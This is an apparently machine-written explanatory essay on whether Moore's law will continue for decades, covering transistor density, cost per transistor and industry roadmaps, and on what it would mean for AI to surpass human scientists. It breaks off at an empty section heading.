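# Will Moore's law last for decades, and will computers surpass human scientists?

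## What the two questions ask

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. The electronics industry has planned around it for half a century, and for much of that time people have disagreed about when it will end. The second question is whether computers will do scientific research better than people, and if so when. Many writers have asked the two questions together because they thought enough computing power would eventually bring machine intelligence. People disagree partly because they have used "Moore's law" and "better than people" to mean several different things.

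### Moore's observation

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, turns a current between two other terminals on or off. A few transistors can carry out a simple logical step, such as detecting whether two inputs are both on, and a processor combines an enormous number of these steps. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which a factory builds the transistors and their wiring together, layer by layer. The factory makes many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, then cuts them apart. According to *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley, Mao and colleagues, 2012), Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors and executed 60,000 instructions per second, while the processors of 2012 had billions of transistors and more than four million times the performance.

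The law is named after Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965 and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained how the cost per component depends on the number of components, such as transistors and resistors, on a chip. Adding components to a simple chip at first makes each one cheaper, because the chip needs much the same silicon and packaging. Past a certain point, crowded chips fail so often in manufacture that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components in 1965. He expected that number to double every year, reaching about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the cost each, and 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this forecast. According to *1965*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of the chip, he had drawn a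 line through five points, the earliest from 1959.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) analyzed what had driven the trend. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, which mostly meant filling the surface with working components instead of gaps and wiring. Chips could keep growing and lines could keep narrowing, but little surface was left to fill, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

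Moore also changed what he measured. The 1965 paper tracked the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, while the 1975 paper plotted the most complex chips on the market. In the history *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) found it curious that people praised the law as a stable measure for business when Moore had revised it within a decade.

### The measures that share the name

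People now apply the name "Moore's law" to at least six quantities. The number of transistors per chip is the closest to Moore's own, but Zhang (2022) points out in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* that a manufacturer can raise this count by making the chip bigger or by putting several pieces of silicon in one package. Zhang prefers transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of area, and puts its doubling time at more than three years. The names of manufacturing generations, or nodes, such as N2 or A14, don't indicate density because they no longer correspond to any physical length on the chip.

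Growth in transistor counts has also slowed. In *What's next for computing?*, Jonathan Koomey (2026) compared the average number of transistors on central processors from 1975 to 2025 with a steady two-year doubling, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The data come from a public database that Koomey built with colleagues at MIT and described in *MIT processor database just released* (2026). Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that doubling was taking three years, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore's Law*.

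Cost per transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process fits 50 percent more transistors on a wafer that costs 60 percent more, each transistor costs more even though density has risen. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson (2025) declared the law dead because the cost of a given area of wafer is rising faster than density.

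The remaining measures concern what a chip does. Most people think of speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. That figure goes back to the Intel executive David House, who combined the effects of more transistors and faster ones. Another measure is energy per operation. Koomey found that the number of computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years over half a century, and later that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. The last measure is price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation. Engineers usually measure speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Bostrom, who acknowledged in a note that it was unclear what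 exactly the law was, proposed using the name for computing power per dollar instead, since designers might find ways to raise that without shrinking transistors.

### Why the measures came apart

In 1998 the choice of measure hardly mattered, because the measures had been rising together. They did so because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM set out in 1974. Suppose a designer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lowers its voltage and current by the same factor. The transistor then takes up half the area and, because power is voltage times current, draws half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and give off the same total heat as before, and each switches about 1.4 times faster. Moore had noticed something similar in 1965, when he wrote that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

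Zhang shows how this turned density into performance. Each generation raised clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work, by a factor of about 1.4. Doubling the transistors in a processor design added another factor of about 1.41, because performance tends to rise with the square root of the number of transistors. Together, the two gains nearly doubled performance with each generation. Over the twenty years before 2005, microprocessor performance rose a thousandfold.

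The rule required a lower supply voltage each time transistors shrank, but the practical minimum is around one volt, according to the University of Cambridge course notes *Deep Submicron and Dark Silicon*. A transistor that runs on a lower supply voltage must also turn on at a lower voltage, which makes it leak more current when it is off. This leakage depends on temperature and does not shrink with the device. The insulating layer under the gate also leaks when it is fewer than about seven atoms thick, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Dennard's 1974 paper ignored leakage, which was negligible then. It now approaches the power that the circuit uses for switching, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law*.

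Once the voltage stopped falling, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 still doubled the number that fit in a given area, but the energy of each switching event fell only by a factor of about 1.4. Heat per unit of area therefore rose by about 40 percent a generation, even if the clock ran no faster. Zhang dates the failure to 2005, and Shape of Code to 2007, the year clock speeds stopped rising. New insulating materials let manufacturers keep shrinking transistors, so density kept growing even though clock speeds did not.

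Designers used the extra transistors to add more processor cores. How much this helps depends on how much of a program can run in parallel. If a tenth of it has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. For calculations that divide up very well, a chip's performance could keep rising long after the speed of a single core had nearly levelled off. Since then, people who disagree about whether Moore's law still holds may both have correct figures, because they may be measuring different things.

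They may also differ only about pace. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* years, and small changes in *d* add up:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 18 months | 59% | about 10,000 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 1,024 times |
| 3 years | 26% | about 100 times |
| 7 years | 10% | about 7 times |

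Lengthening the doubling time from two years to three reduces the improvement over two decades by nine-tenths. With a doubling time of seven years, growth is still exponential, and someone could fairly say that chips will improve "for decades", though at far below the historical pace. A forecast about Moore's law therefore can't be checked unless it specifies a measure and a doubling time.

### What would count as surpassing scientists

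The question about research has the same trouble. "Surpassing humans in scientific work" could refer to any of four thresholds:

1. Single result: a machine produces one finding that people had looked for and failed to reach.
2. Separate tasks: machines do most of the individual jobs in research, such as writing code, searching the literature or designing an experiment, better and more cheaply than researchers do.
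3. Whole project: a machine takes a piece of research from the choice of question to an established finding.
4. Whole field: machines make human researchers unnecessary across a discipline, so that adding a person no longer improves the work.

Chess engines are a useful test case because nobody disputes their strength. If analyzing chess positions counts as research, engines passed the single-result threshold long ago by finding moves that strong players had overlooked. They also meet the whole-field standard if the field consists only of choosing moves, but that field has fixed rules and every game ends in a score. Engines cannot do the other jobs in a laboratory, or even write a readable history of an opening, so they are far from the threshold for separate tasks in science at large.

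Suppose a mathematician picks an open problem and suggests a line of attack, a machine finds a proof, and a proof-checking program confirms every step. The proof is a checkable result, meaning a mechanical test can quickly settle whether it is correct, and it meets the single-result threshold regardless of who guided the work. Whether it comes close to a whole project depends on how much the guidance mattered. That is hard to judge afterwards, because nobody has seen what the machine would have done alone. The obvious test is to give the machine the problem without hints, but a person would still have chosen the problem.

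A drug is harder to classify. Suppose a machine designs a molecule that looks more promising than anything chemists have proposed. The machine may have beaten chemists at design, but only a trial can show whether the molecule helps patients, and that takes years, doctors to run it and volunteers to take the drug. Until the trial ends, it is unclear whether the machine has met even the single-result threshold. A chemist's molecule would need the same trial, so the delay is not evidence that chemists are better. It does mean that a machine could outdo every chemist at design while medicine still needed people and advanced little faster.

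Two recent cases come from chip design. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in 2026 that changes proposed by its models had cut the circuit area of two units of its own AI chip by about 13 and 10 percent. On a flagship graphics processor from AMD, the models improved on heavily optimised designs by up to 14 percent, roughly a year of progress in under five months. The models did expert work on separate tasks, within projects that engineers had set up. AI agents at the startup Architect Labs did more of a whole project. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes how they read papers, chose a concept, then designed and verified a processor with a new instruction set. In simulation, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core across 25 test programs, and 3.83 times on the 15 that weren't used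 to tune the design. People still chose the programs it had to run well, and no factory has yet made the chip.

Some forecasts are about machines that would exceed all four thresholds. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. Machines could replace the researchers in one discipline without reaching that level, if they were as good as those researchers and cheaper.

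### How the questions came to be joined

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) recalled that the first electronic computers led John von Neumann and Alan Turing to hope that people might soon understand thinking well enough to duplicate it. Thirty years later, machines seemed no closer to human performance in most areas. Moravec had already offered an explanation in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He estimated that the computers of the day had about a million times less processing power than animal nervous systems. He argued that researchers were wasting their effort on clever shortcuts that might not exist, much as early aircraft builders had struggled with engines that were too weak. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, and he thought electronics could close the gap in a decade. If his argument is right,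 how soon machines become intelligent depends heavily on how fast chips improve.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed at once. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times the millionfold increase Moravec asked for. He also suspected that existing computers could do it if somebody knew how to program them. Yet he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's increase, since more power could make the missing ideas easier to find.

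Writers continued to link the two questions after the exchange. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster machines, and in a paper the same year Bostrom used estimates of the brain's computing capacity to predict when superintelligence would arrive. Others took human-level AI just as seriously without assuming this link. Muehlhauser (2012) declined to assume either that Moore's law would continue or that hardware determines progress in software. Without the assumption about hardware, a slowdown in chips is much weaker evidence about when machines might overtake scientists.

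## The case that chips will keep improving for decades

People who expect decades more of Moore's law usually mean that transistor density will keep rising. They point to a long record of mistaken announcements that the law was over, and to engineering plans that now extend to about 2041.

### The record of false alarms

In the early 2020s, some writers on AI argued from past false alarms, roughly as follows. Transistor density has risen steadily for half a century, while well-informed people have repeatedly explained why it was about to stop. They often had a real obstacle in view, but engineers found a way around each one. Anyone who hears a new warning should therefore ask for better reasons than the earlier warnings had. This argument is consistent with the law eventually ending, and with the end being sudden.

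Chipmakers had made the same complaint in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a forecast the industry used to write jointly, which *Looking to the Future* quotes. They wrote that publications had announced the end of Moore's law every five to ten years since the 1980s, yet the trend had continued because a new method of scaling took over whenever an old one ran out. However, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016), the roadmap's 2015 edition suggested that by 2021 manufacturers would no longer find it worthwhile to shrink transistors, although they could probably keep raising density by layering them.

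Transistor density kept rising after 2021. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, fitted about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre with its N5 process of 2020. With N2, which entered production in 2025, the figure is about 236 million, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026). The 2015 analysis was more accurate about dimensions. Neighbouring gates were 45 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) apart in TSMC's N3 process, and imec, a Belgian research centre, gives about 48 nm for the N2 generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Manufacturers gained most of the extra density by means other than placing gates closer together.

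This record gives some reason to doubt the next prediction that Moore's law is ending, but it can't show that the prediction is wrong, because any trend that eventually ends will have outlasted every earlier prediction of its end. Dennard scaling held for about thirty years and then failed within a few years. Optimists have better evidence in the laboratory, where the next few methods of raising density already exist in some form.

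### Shorter cells

The most detailed plan comes from imec, which develops manufacturing methods with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others. In May 2026 its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented a new roadmap that runs from N2, today's leading node, to A2 in about 2041, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). The A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre.

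Chip designers assemble a processor from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each carry out a simple logical function. Cells in the same library share a height, while their widths depend on the gate pitch, the distance from the centre of one gate to the centre of the next. Engineers estimate density by multiplying gate pitch by cell height, which gives the area of a basic slice of logic. Cell height depends on wiring, so engineers count it in tracks, the parallel wires that fit across the cell. An N2 cell has six tracks spaced 22 nm apart, which makes it 132 nm high.

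On imec's roadmap, gate pitch falls only from 48 nm at the N2 node to 42 nm at A10, A7 and A5, and then to 39 nm at A3. Cell height falls from about 132 nm to 50 nm. Most of the gain in density has to come from shorter cells, and the shortest ones need a new kind of transistor.

### From fins to stacks

In the flat transistors that manufacturers used until the 2010s, the gate lay on top of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. As channels got shorter, the gate lost control of the current, and transistors leaked when they were supposed to be off. The fin transistor, or FinFET, solved this by standing the channel on edge so that the gate could cover three of its sides. Taller fins carried more current but were more fragile. Using fewer fins per transistor saved space but made the transistor slower.

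Manufacturers have begun to replace the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets of silicon, with the gate completely surrounding each sheet. These gate-all-around or nanosheet transistors leak less, and designers can choose wide sheets for speed or narrow ones to save power. They are already on sale. Samsung used them in a chip for cryptocurrency mining in 2022, Intel stacks four sheets in its 18A process, and TSMC stacks three in N2. imec expects nanosheets to last through A10, with help from an insulating wall that lets neighbouring transistors sit closer together. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, leaves open whether manufacturers will also use them at A7.

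The complementary transistor, or CFET, comes after nanosheets. Chips use n-type transistors, which conduct when the gate voltage is high, and p-type transistors, which conduct when it is low. Logic circuits pair them so that one is off while the other is on, which wastes little power. In today's cells the two types lie side by side with a gap between them. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the gap no longer adds to the cell's area.

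Stacking transistors does not double density, because the cell still needs room for wires to reach both of them. In Intel's experiments, logic circuits shrank by 30 to 50 percent, according to Always Be Curious. Stacked transistors are also harder to make. In a monolithic CFET, the factory makes both transistors from one tall stack of layers on a single wafer. In a sequential CFET, it bonds a second layer of silicon over the first, and the alignment has to be extremely accurate. With either method, any very hot step in making the upper transistor can ruin the lower one.

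Several laboratories have made working CFETs. VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026) lists stacked transistors from Samsung at a gate pitch of 42 nm, the same pitch that imec plans for A10 to A5. TSMC has shown ring oscillators of about 1,000 transistors, according to 聯合新聞網's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*. A ring oscillator, a loop of simple circuits that keeps switching back and forth, is a standard test of a new device. In June 2026 imec reported a better way to connect the lower transistor from the back of the wafer. The method raised that transistor's current fivefold and increased the share of lower transistors that survived manufacture from 45 to 85 percent. That share is still far too low for a processor, which has billions of transistors and needs nearly all of them to work.

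CFETs may also do less for speed than for density. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports simulations of a 15-stage ring oscillator in A7, A5 and A3 cells. The goal was to maintain its speed at each node while limiting the rise in power per unit of area. Smaller cells have narrower channels, which carry less current, so each node needed a further change. At A7, reducing the gate's stray capacitance was enough to match an N2 circuit. A5 also needed the insulating wall, and A3 needed silicon with a different crystal orientation for each type of transistor.

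IBM took the sequential route with its nanostack prototype. Its researchers offset the upper transistor from the lower one rather than aligning them, which makes both transistors easier to wire and leaves room for wider sheets. More Than Moore put the product of gate pitch and cell height at 2,958 square nanometres, against 6,045 for IBM's own 2 nm technology. An aligned stack would have come to 3,953, so the offset accounts for about a third of the reduction.

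In June 2026, IBM (2026) put the nanostack's density at nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice that of the 2 nm chip it unveiled in 2021. The working circuit it reported was an inverter, which turns a high voltage into a low one and needs only two transistors. IBM projects gains over the 2 nm chip of up to 50 percent in speed and 70 percent in efficiency, and sees a path to production in as little as five years. The 2021 chip is a reason for caution about density, since IBM originally reported 333 million transistors per square millimetre for it, while TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, reaches 236 million. More Than Moore used a standard formula to estimate 382 to 548 million for the nanostack, and even the low estimate would be a large advance on N2.

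Near the end of the roadmap, at A2, imec plans to replace the silicon in the channel. Imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains that shorter channels must be thinner to limit leakage, and that very thin silicon carries current badly. Compounds such as molybdenum disulphide might avoid this problem because they form layers a single molecule thick. Imec, TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML have built both types of transistor from such materials at a 50 nm pitch on a full-size 300 mm wafer, using standard production tools. James reported in *Post-silicon era gets closer* (2026) that 94 percent of the devices worked.

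### Power from the back, finer printing and stacked chips

Making cells shorter also requires moving wires out of the way. On most chips, power comes in at the top and may pass through 15 or more layers of metal before it reaches the transistors. Some energy is lost on the way, and the power wires take up space that signal wires could use. Backside power delivery thins the wafer and brings the power in from underneath. Intel already uses it in 18A. TSMC will introduce it with A16, which it expects to reach volume production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Compared with N2P, an improved N2, TSMC expects A16 to raise chip density by 7 to 10 percent and cut power by 15 to 20 percent at the same speed. imec considers backside power necessary for CFETs.

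Factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The smallest detail they can print in one exposure is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Today's machines have an aperture of 0.33 and print lines 13 nm wide. With equal gaps between them, the lines repeat every 26 nm, so these machines can't print wires that repeat every 22 nm in a single exposure. Newer "High-NA" machines, with an aperture of 0.55, print 8 nm lines that repeat every 16 nm. The wires at A3 would repeat every 12 to 16 nm. A "Hyper-NA" machine with an aperture of 0.75 would reach about 12 nm by the same proportion, and imec thinks A3 may need one. ASML has delivered High-NA machines to Intel, but Hyper-NA is only on the roadmap.

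A factory can also print fine patterns by exposing the wafer more than once, though this adds steps. TSMC has no plans to use High-NA machines for any node through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president there, said the machines were "very, very expensive" and that his engineers kept finding ways to do without them. TSMC could therefore still improve its chips by adopting High-NA later, if its customers will pay for it.

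Chipmakers can also fit more into a given area by stacking whole layers of circuitry. In imec's version, called CMOS 2.0, the factory would build dense logic on the newest node, put memory, power management and external connections on separate layers made with cheaper technology, and then bond the layers together. Some of the roadmap's largest gains are for memory close to the processor. On the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects the chips in a package, memory density would rise from about 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre between N2 and A2. Such gains could make a computer a good deal faster without shrinking its logic transistors.

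### How much denser chips would get

Multiplying gate pitch by cell height at each node gives the density that imec's roadmap implies. The dimensions and dates below come from Tom's Hardware:

| Node | Date | Gate pitch | Cell height | Tracks | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025–26 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5.5 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 5.5 | 1.54 |
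| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 4.5 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 4 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3 | 3.25 |

Cells become about 3.25 times smaller. Closer gates contribute a factor of 1.23 and shorter cells a factor of 2.64.

These figures already include the stacking of n-type on p-type transistors (CFETs). In its September article, imec credits this stacking for the reduction to three tracks, so doubling 3.25 again for CFETs would count the same gain twice. Almost half of the improvement, measured in doublings, comes after A7 and depends on CFETs. In November 2026 Vandenameele predicted that CFETs would arrive commercially at A5 in 2036, three years later than imec had suggested in the middle of the year, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). The A7 figure could still hold despite the delay if nanosheets can be extended to that node.

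Some reports put the total gain at ten to twelve times. Counting the transistors in separate layers of circuitry can give that figure, but comparing cell sizes alone can't. Three bonded layers of A3 logic would hold nearly ten times as many transistors as one layer of N2 over the same area, and four layers would hold thirteen times as many.

People disagree about whether such a total counts as density. Huawei, which cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing tools, folds its logic circuits into layers and reports 238 million transistors per square millimetre for a 2026 phone chip, 53.5 percent more than before. That would put it level with TSMC's N2. More Than Moore rejects the comparison because by that method anyone could bond five ordinary chips together and claim a fivefold gain. It does accept IBM's nanostack, where the two layers form a single cell. The extra layers in a bonded chip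 can be useful, but the factory must make each one, and the total is a poor measure of whether transistors are improving.

The published dates for A3 vary too. Tom's Hardware gives 2038. Another imec roadmap, which Wccftech described, puts the first node below 1 nm in 2034 and a node below 0.2 nm in 2046. If the nodes on that roadmap are three years apart, A3 would arrive in 2040. Increasing density by a factor of 3.25 from 2026 would mean doubling it about every seven years if A3 arrives in 2038, or about every eight if it arrives in 2040.

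TSMC's plans are a useful check on imec's roadmap because the company has to sell what it announces. A14, due in 2028, would raise logic density by a factor of 1.23 over N2, almost the same as imec's 1.22. For A13, a year later, TSMC promises only about 6 percent less area, a trade-off that lets customers reuse their A14 designs. Density would rise 23 percent in the three years from N2 to A14, and at that rate it would double in about ten years. imec's average is faster because its roadmap speeds up in the 2030s, with density doubling every six to seven years from A7 to A3. TSMC has firm commercial plans for the near-term gains, but the faster gains depend on a transistor that no factory yet mass-produces.

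Kevin Zhang is nevertheless confident. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, he said each generation improves density by roughly 20 percent, performance by 15 percent and power efficiency by 30 percent, and he expected the trend to continue beyond A14. When More Than Moore asked whether Moore's law was still alive, he answered, "I don't care." TSMC has some reason for that attitude, because it sells chips to data centres, and electricity is a large part of their costs. It expects A14 to use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed. If every three-year generation did as well, the energy needed for a given computation would halve about every six years, much faster than density would double at TSMC's rate. These figures don't show whether cost per transistor will fall.

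Most of the slowdown has also already happened. According to More Than Moore, TSMC's densest logic went from 108 million transistors per square millimetre at N7, which entered production in 2018, to 236 million at N2, a doubling in about six years. imec's roadmap would continue at only a slightly slower pace, which lends support to the expectation that chips will keep improving as they have since 2018.

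At the historical rate of doubling every two years, chips would be 64 times denser by 2038, but the roadmap projects only 3.25 times. In *Is Moore's law dead?*, imec accepts that the law in its traditional sense may be slowing and looks to other technologies to keep computing power growing. The roadmap also ends in about 2041, so a forecast of several decades has to assume that engineers will find further methods after that.

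## The case that Moore's law is ending

Some people who say Moore's law is over mean that the number of transistors on a chip no longer doubles every two years, while others mean that transistors have stopped getting cheaper. Evidence for one claim doesn't settle the other. The claim about cost is the more serious challenge to the law, since Moore expected chips to become denser because that would make each component cheaper.

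### Transistor counts

Koomey compared the processors of 1975 to 2025 with a two-year doubling, using the geometric mean of each year's transistor counts (the *n*th root of the product of *n* counts). A few giant chips affect the geometric mean much less than an ordinary average. For a chip with 1 billion transistors and one with 100 billion, the geometric mean is 10 billion, while the ordinary average is 50.5 billion. Koomey then fitted a regression line through the yearly figures. The team behind the database, MIT Processor DB, also set out to cover graphics processors and more specialised chips.

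This method tracks the typical processor, not the largest, so the average would fall if manufacturers brought out more small, cheap processors, even if the best chips kept pace. But Intel's processors also suggest a slowdown. They began to fall behind a two-year doubling around 2000, and by 2018 they had about a fifteenth of the transistors that rate implied. Doubling every two years for those eighteen years would have multiplied the count by 512. The actual increase was about a fifteenth of that, or 34-fold, so the count doubled roughly every three and a half years.

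The computer scientist John Hennessy of Stanford University (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, expects the gap to keep widening, particularly for memory. Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory that uses six transistors per bit. Recent nodes have improved SRAM little. Jacobs reports in *IBM unveils sub-1-nanometer chip architecture that stacks 100 billion transistors* that the step from 3 nm to 2 nm increased SRAM density only modestly.

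Poor memory scaling matters because memory takes up so much of a chip. According to Hennessy, it occupies 44 percent of the area of the TPU v2, an early Google AI chip, and 33 percent of an Intel processor core. If a new node made everything else on the TPU 20 percent denser but left the memory unchanged, the chip would shrink only to 91 percent of its old area, and its overall density would rise by about 10 percent. IBM reports a 40 percent improvement in SRAM scaling for its nanostack, which would ease the problem if the design reaches production.

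Few optimists dispute that growth in transistor density has slowed, since imec's own roadmap implies a doubling time of about seven years. They can reply that chipmakers still fit more transistors into each processor by using more silicon. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia's graphics processors had grown almost as large as a lithography machine can expose in one step, so from 2024 the company joined two pieces of silicon into one processor. This method can keep raising the number of transistors per processor, but it doesn't by itself make each transistor cheaper.

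### The cost of each transistor

When density doubled with each generation, a wafer could become much more expensive and transistors would still get cheaper. If a wafer costs 30 percent more and holds twice as many transistors, each one costs 35 percent less. In *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson recalls that Moore said in the 1990s that the law would fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30 percent. That limit left a wide margin, because with density doubling, the cost per area would have had to double before transistors stopped getting cheaper.

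When density rises more slowly than the cost of a wafer, each transistor becomes more expensive. If a wafer costs 50 percent more and holds 20 percent more transistors, each transistor costs 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as much as before. Density would have to rise by 50 percent to keep the cost per transistor level.

Hutcheson also gives a milder example, in which density rises over two years by only 7 percent, the low end of what TSMC expects from A16. If inflation is 4 percent a year, or 8.2 percent over the two years, a transistor then costs about 1 percent more. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts general inflation as a rise in the cost of chips. Relative to other goods, the transistor has become about 6.5 percent cheaper. However, Hutcheson adds that 8.2 percent is optimistic because it leaves out the growing complexity of manufacturing, which Hutcheson blamed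 in 2025 for wafer costs rising faster than density.

Real figures are hard to find because TSMC and its rivals don't publish what they charge. The usual estimates are $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $30,000 for a 2 nm one, which PhoneArena's *TSMC officially enters the 2nm chipset realm* passes on from unnamed reports. With Kevin Zhang's figure of roughly 20 percent more density a generation, these prices give the same 25 percent increase as the worked example. Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way:

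| Comparison | Change in wafer price | Gain in density | Change in price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 2 nm at $30,000, 3 nm at $20,000 | +50% | 20% | +25% |
| Same prices, with 44% of the chip memory that doesn't shrink | +50% | 10% | +36% |
| TSMC 2 nm at $30,000, 3 nm at $23,000 | +30% | 20% | +9% |
| Rapidus 2 nm at $18,500–21,500, TSMC 3 nm at $20,000 | −7.5% to +7.5% | 20% | −23% to −10% |

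The $23,000 in the third row includes a 15 percent increase in 3 nm prices. *Кремниевые пластины TSMC дорожают* (2026) reports that TSMC planned this increase for the second half of 2026. It also gives the prices that Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, intends to charge for 2 nm wafers. The last row assumes that Rapidus matches TSMC's density, and a newcomer may set low prices to win customers, regardless of its costs. Every row assumes that the same share of chips work, although a new process usually starts with more defects.

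These prices are currently a poor guide to costs. TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). The price of a 3 nm wafer rose 15 percent that year, but making one did not become 15 percent harder. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*, attributes the increases to the bargaining power that AI orders give the two companies. TSMC also plans to charge 10 percent more in 2027, even for older nodes, an increase that its spokesperson called "not opportunistic", according to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*. Customers are paying more per transistor, but part of the increase is profit that competition or a fall in demand could remove.

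*Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the analyst Ben Bajarin (2026), estimates manufacturing costs directly. In Bajarin's model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at TSMC's N5 node and about $11 at A16, though the A16 figure could be anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens. By these estimates, the cost per transistor was almost flat for several nodes and began to rise at N2. Bajarin is more confident that costs are rising than in the exact figures.

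The model probably shows the trend at its worst. A defect anywhere on a chip can ruin it, so a large chip is more likely to fail than a small one, and AI chips are among the largest. The increase might be smaller for a phone processor made on the same node. The wafer price used in the model also includes TSMC's profit.

Flash memory, which stores data in phones and data centres, shows that a more complicated process can still lower costs. When the chipmaker SK Hynix raised the number of layers in its flash chips from 238 to 321, each wafer held 44 percent more memory and took 30 percent more processing steps, according to Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*. If cost rose in line with the number of steps, each bit became about 10 percent cheaper. Flash suits stacking because the factory can etch and fill about a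 hundred layers together. Makers of logic chips have no comparable method, since stacking one transistor on another adds difficult steps for a gain of well under a factor of two.

### Factories and machines

Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Bajarin puts the capital needed to make 50,000 advanced wafers a month at about $16 billion for N5 and $28–30 billion for N2 and A16. N5 entered production in 2020 and N2 in 2025, so the cost grew at a rate that would double it in about six years. That is slower than Rock's law but close to the rate at which density has been growing.

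If a factory runs at full capacity and its owner spreads the investment over five years, or 3 million wafers, each wafer carries roughly $5,300 of capital cost at N5 and $9,300 to $10,000 at N2. TSMC's densest logic became 1.71 times as dense between those nodes, so the capital cost per transistor rose by only 2 to 10 percent. It would have risen more for a chip with a lot of memory. Factory costs help explain why transistors stopped getting cheaper, but they can't account for a doubling like the one in Bajarin's model. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as defects, memory that barely shrinks and higher profits.

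Some of the increase may also be temporary. Bajarin estimates that chipmakers reused 60 to 70 percent of their equipment at the last major transition and can reuse far less now, because nanosheet transistors and backside power need different tools. If nanosheets last through A10, as imec expects, chipmakers should be able to reuse more of the new equipment for the next few nodes. They would then have to buy new tools again for stacked transistors.

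TSMC's decision to do without High-NA lithography through 2029 fits the argument about cost better than any argument about physical limits, since the machines are already available. Making equally fine wiring without them takes extra steps. Wong and colleagues describe how imec used an ordinary EUV machine to make two layers of wiring that repeats every 16 nm, about the limit for a single High-NA exposure. The researchers printed a coarser pattern, coated the edges of its lines with another material, and used the coatings to mark out twice as many lines. More than 80 percent of the test wiring worked. The added deposition and etching are the kind of complexity that Hutcheson says is making wafers more expensive.

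### The growing research effort

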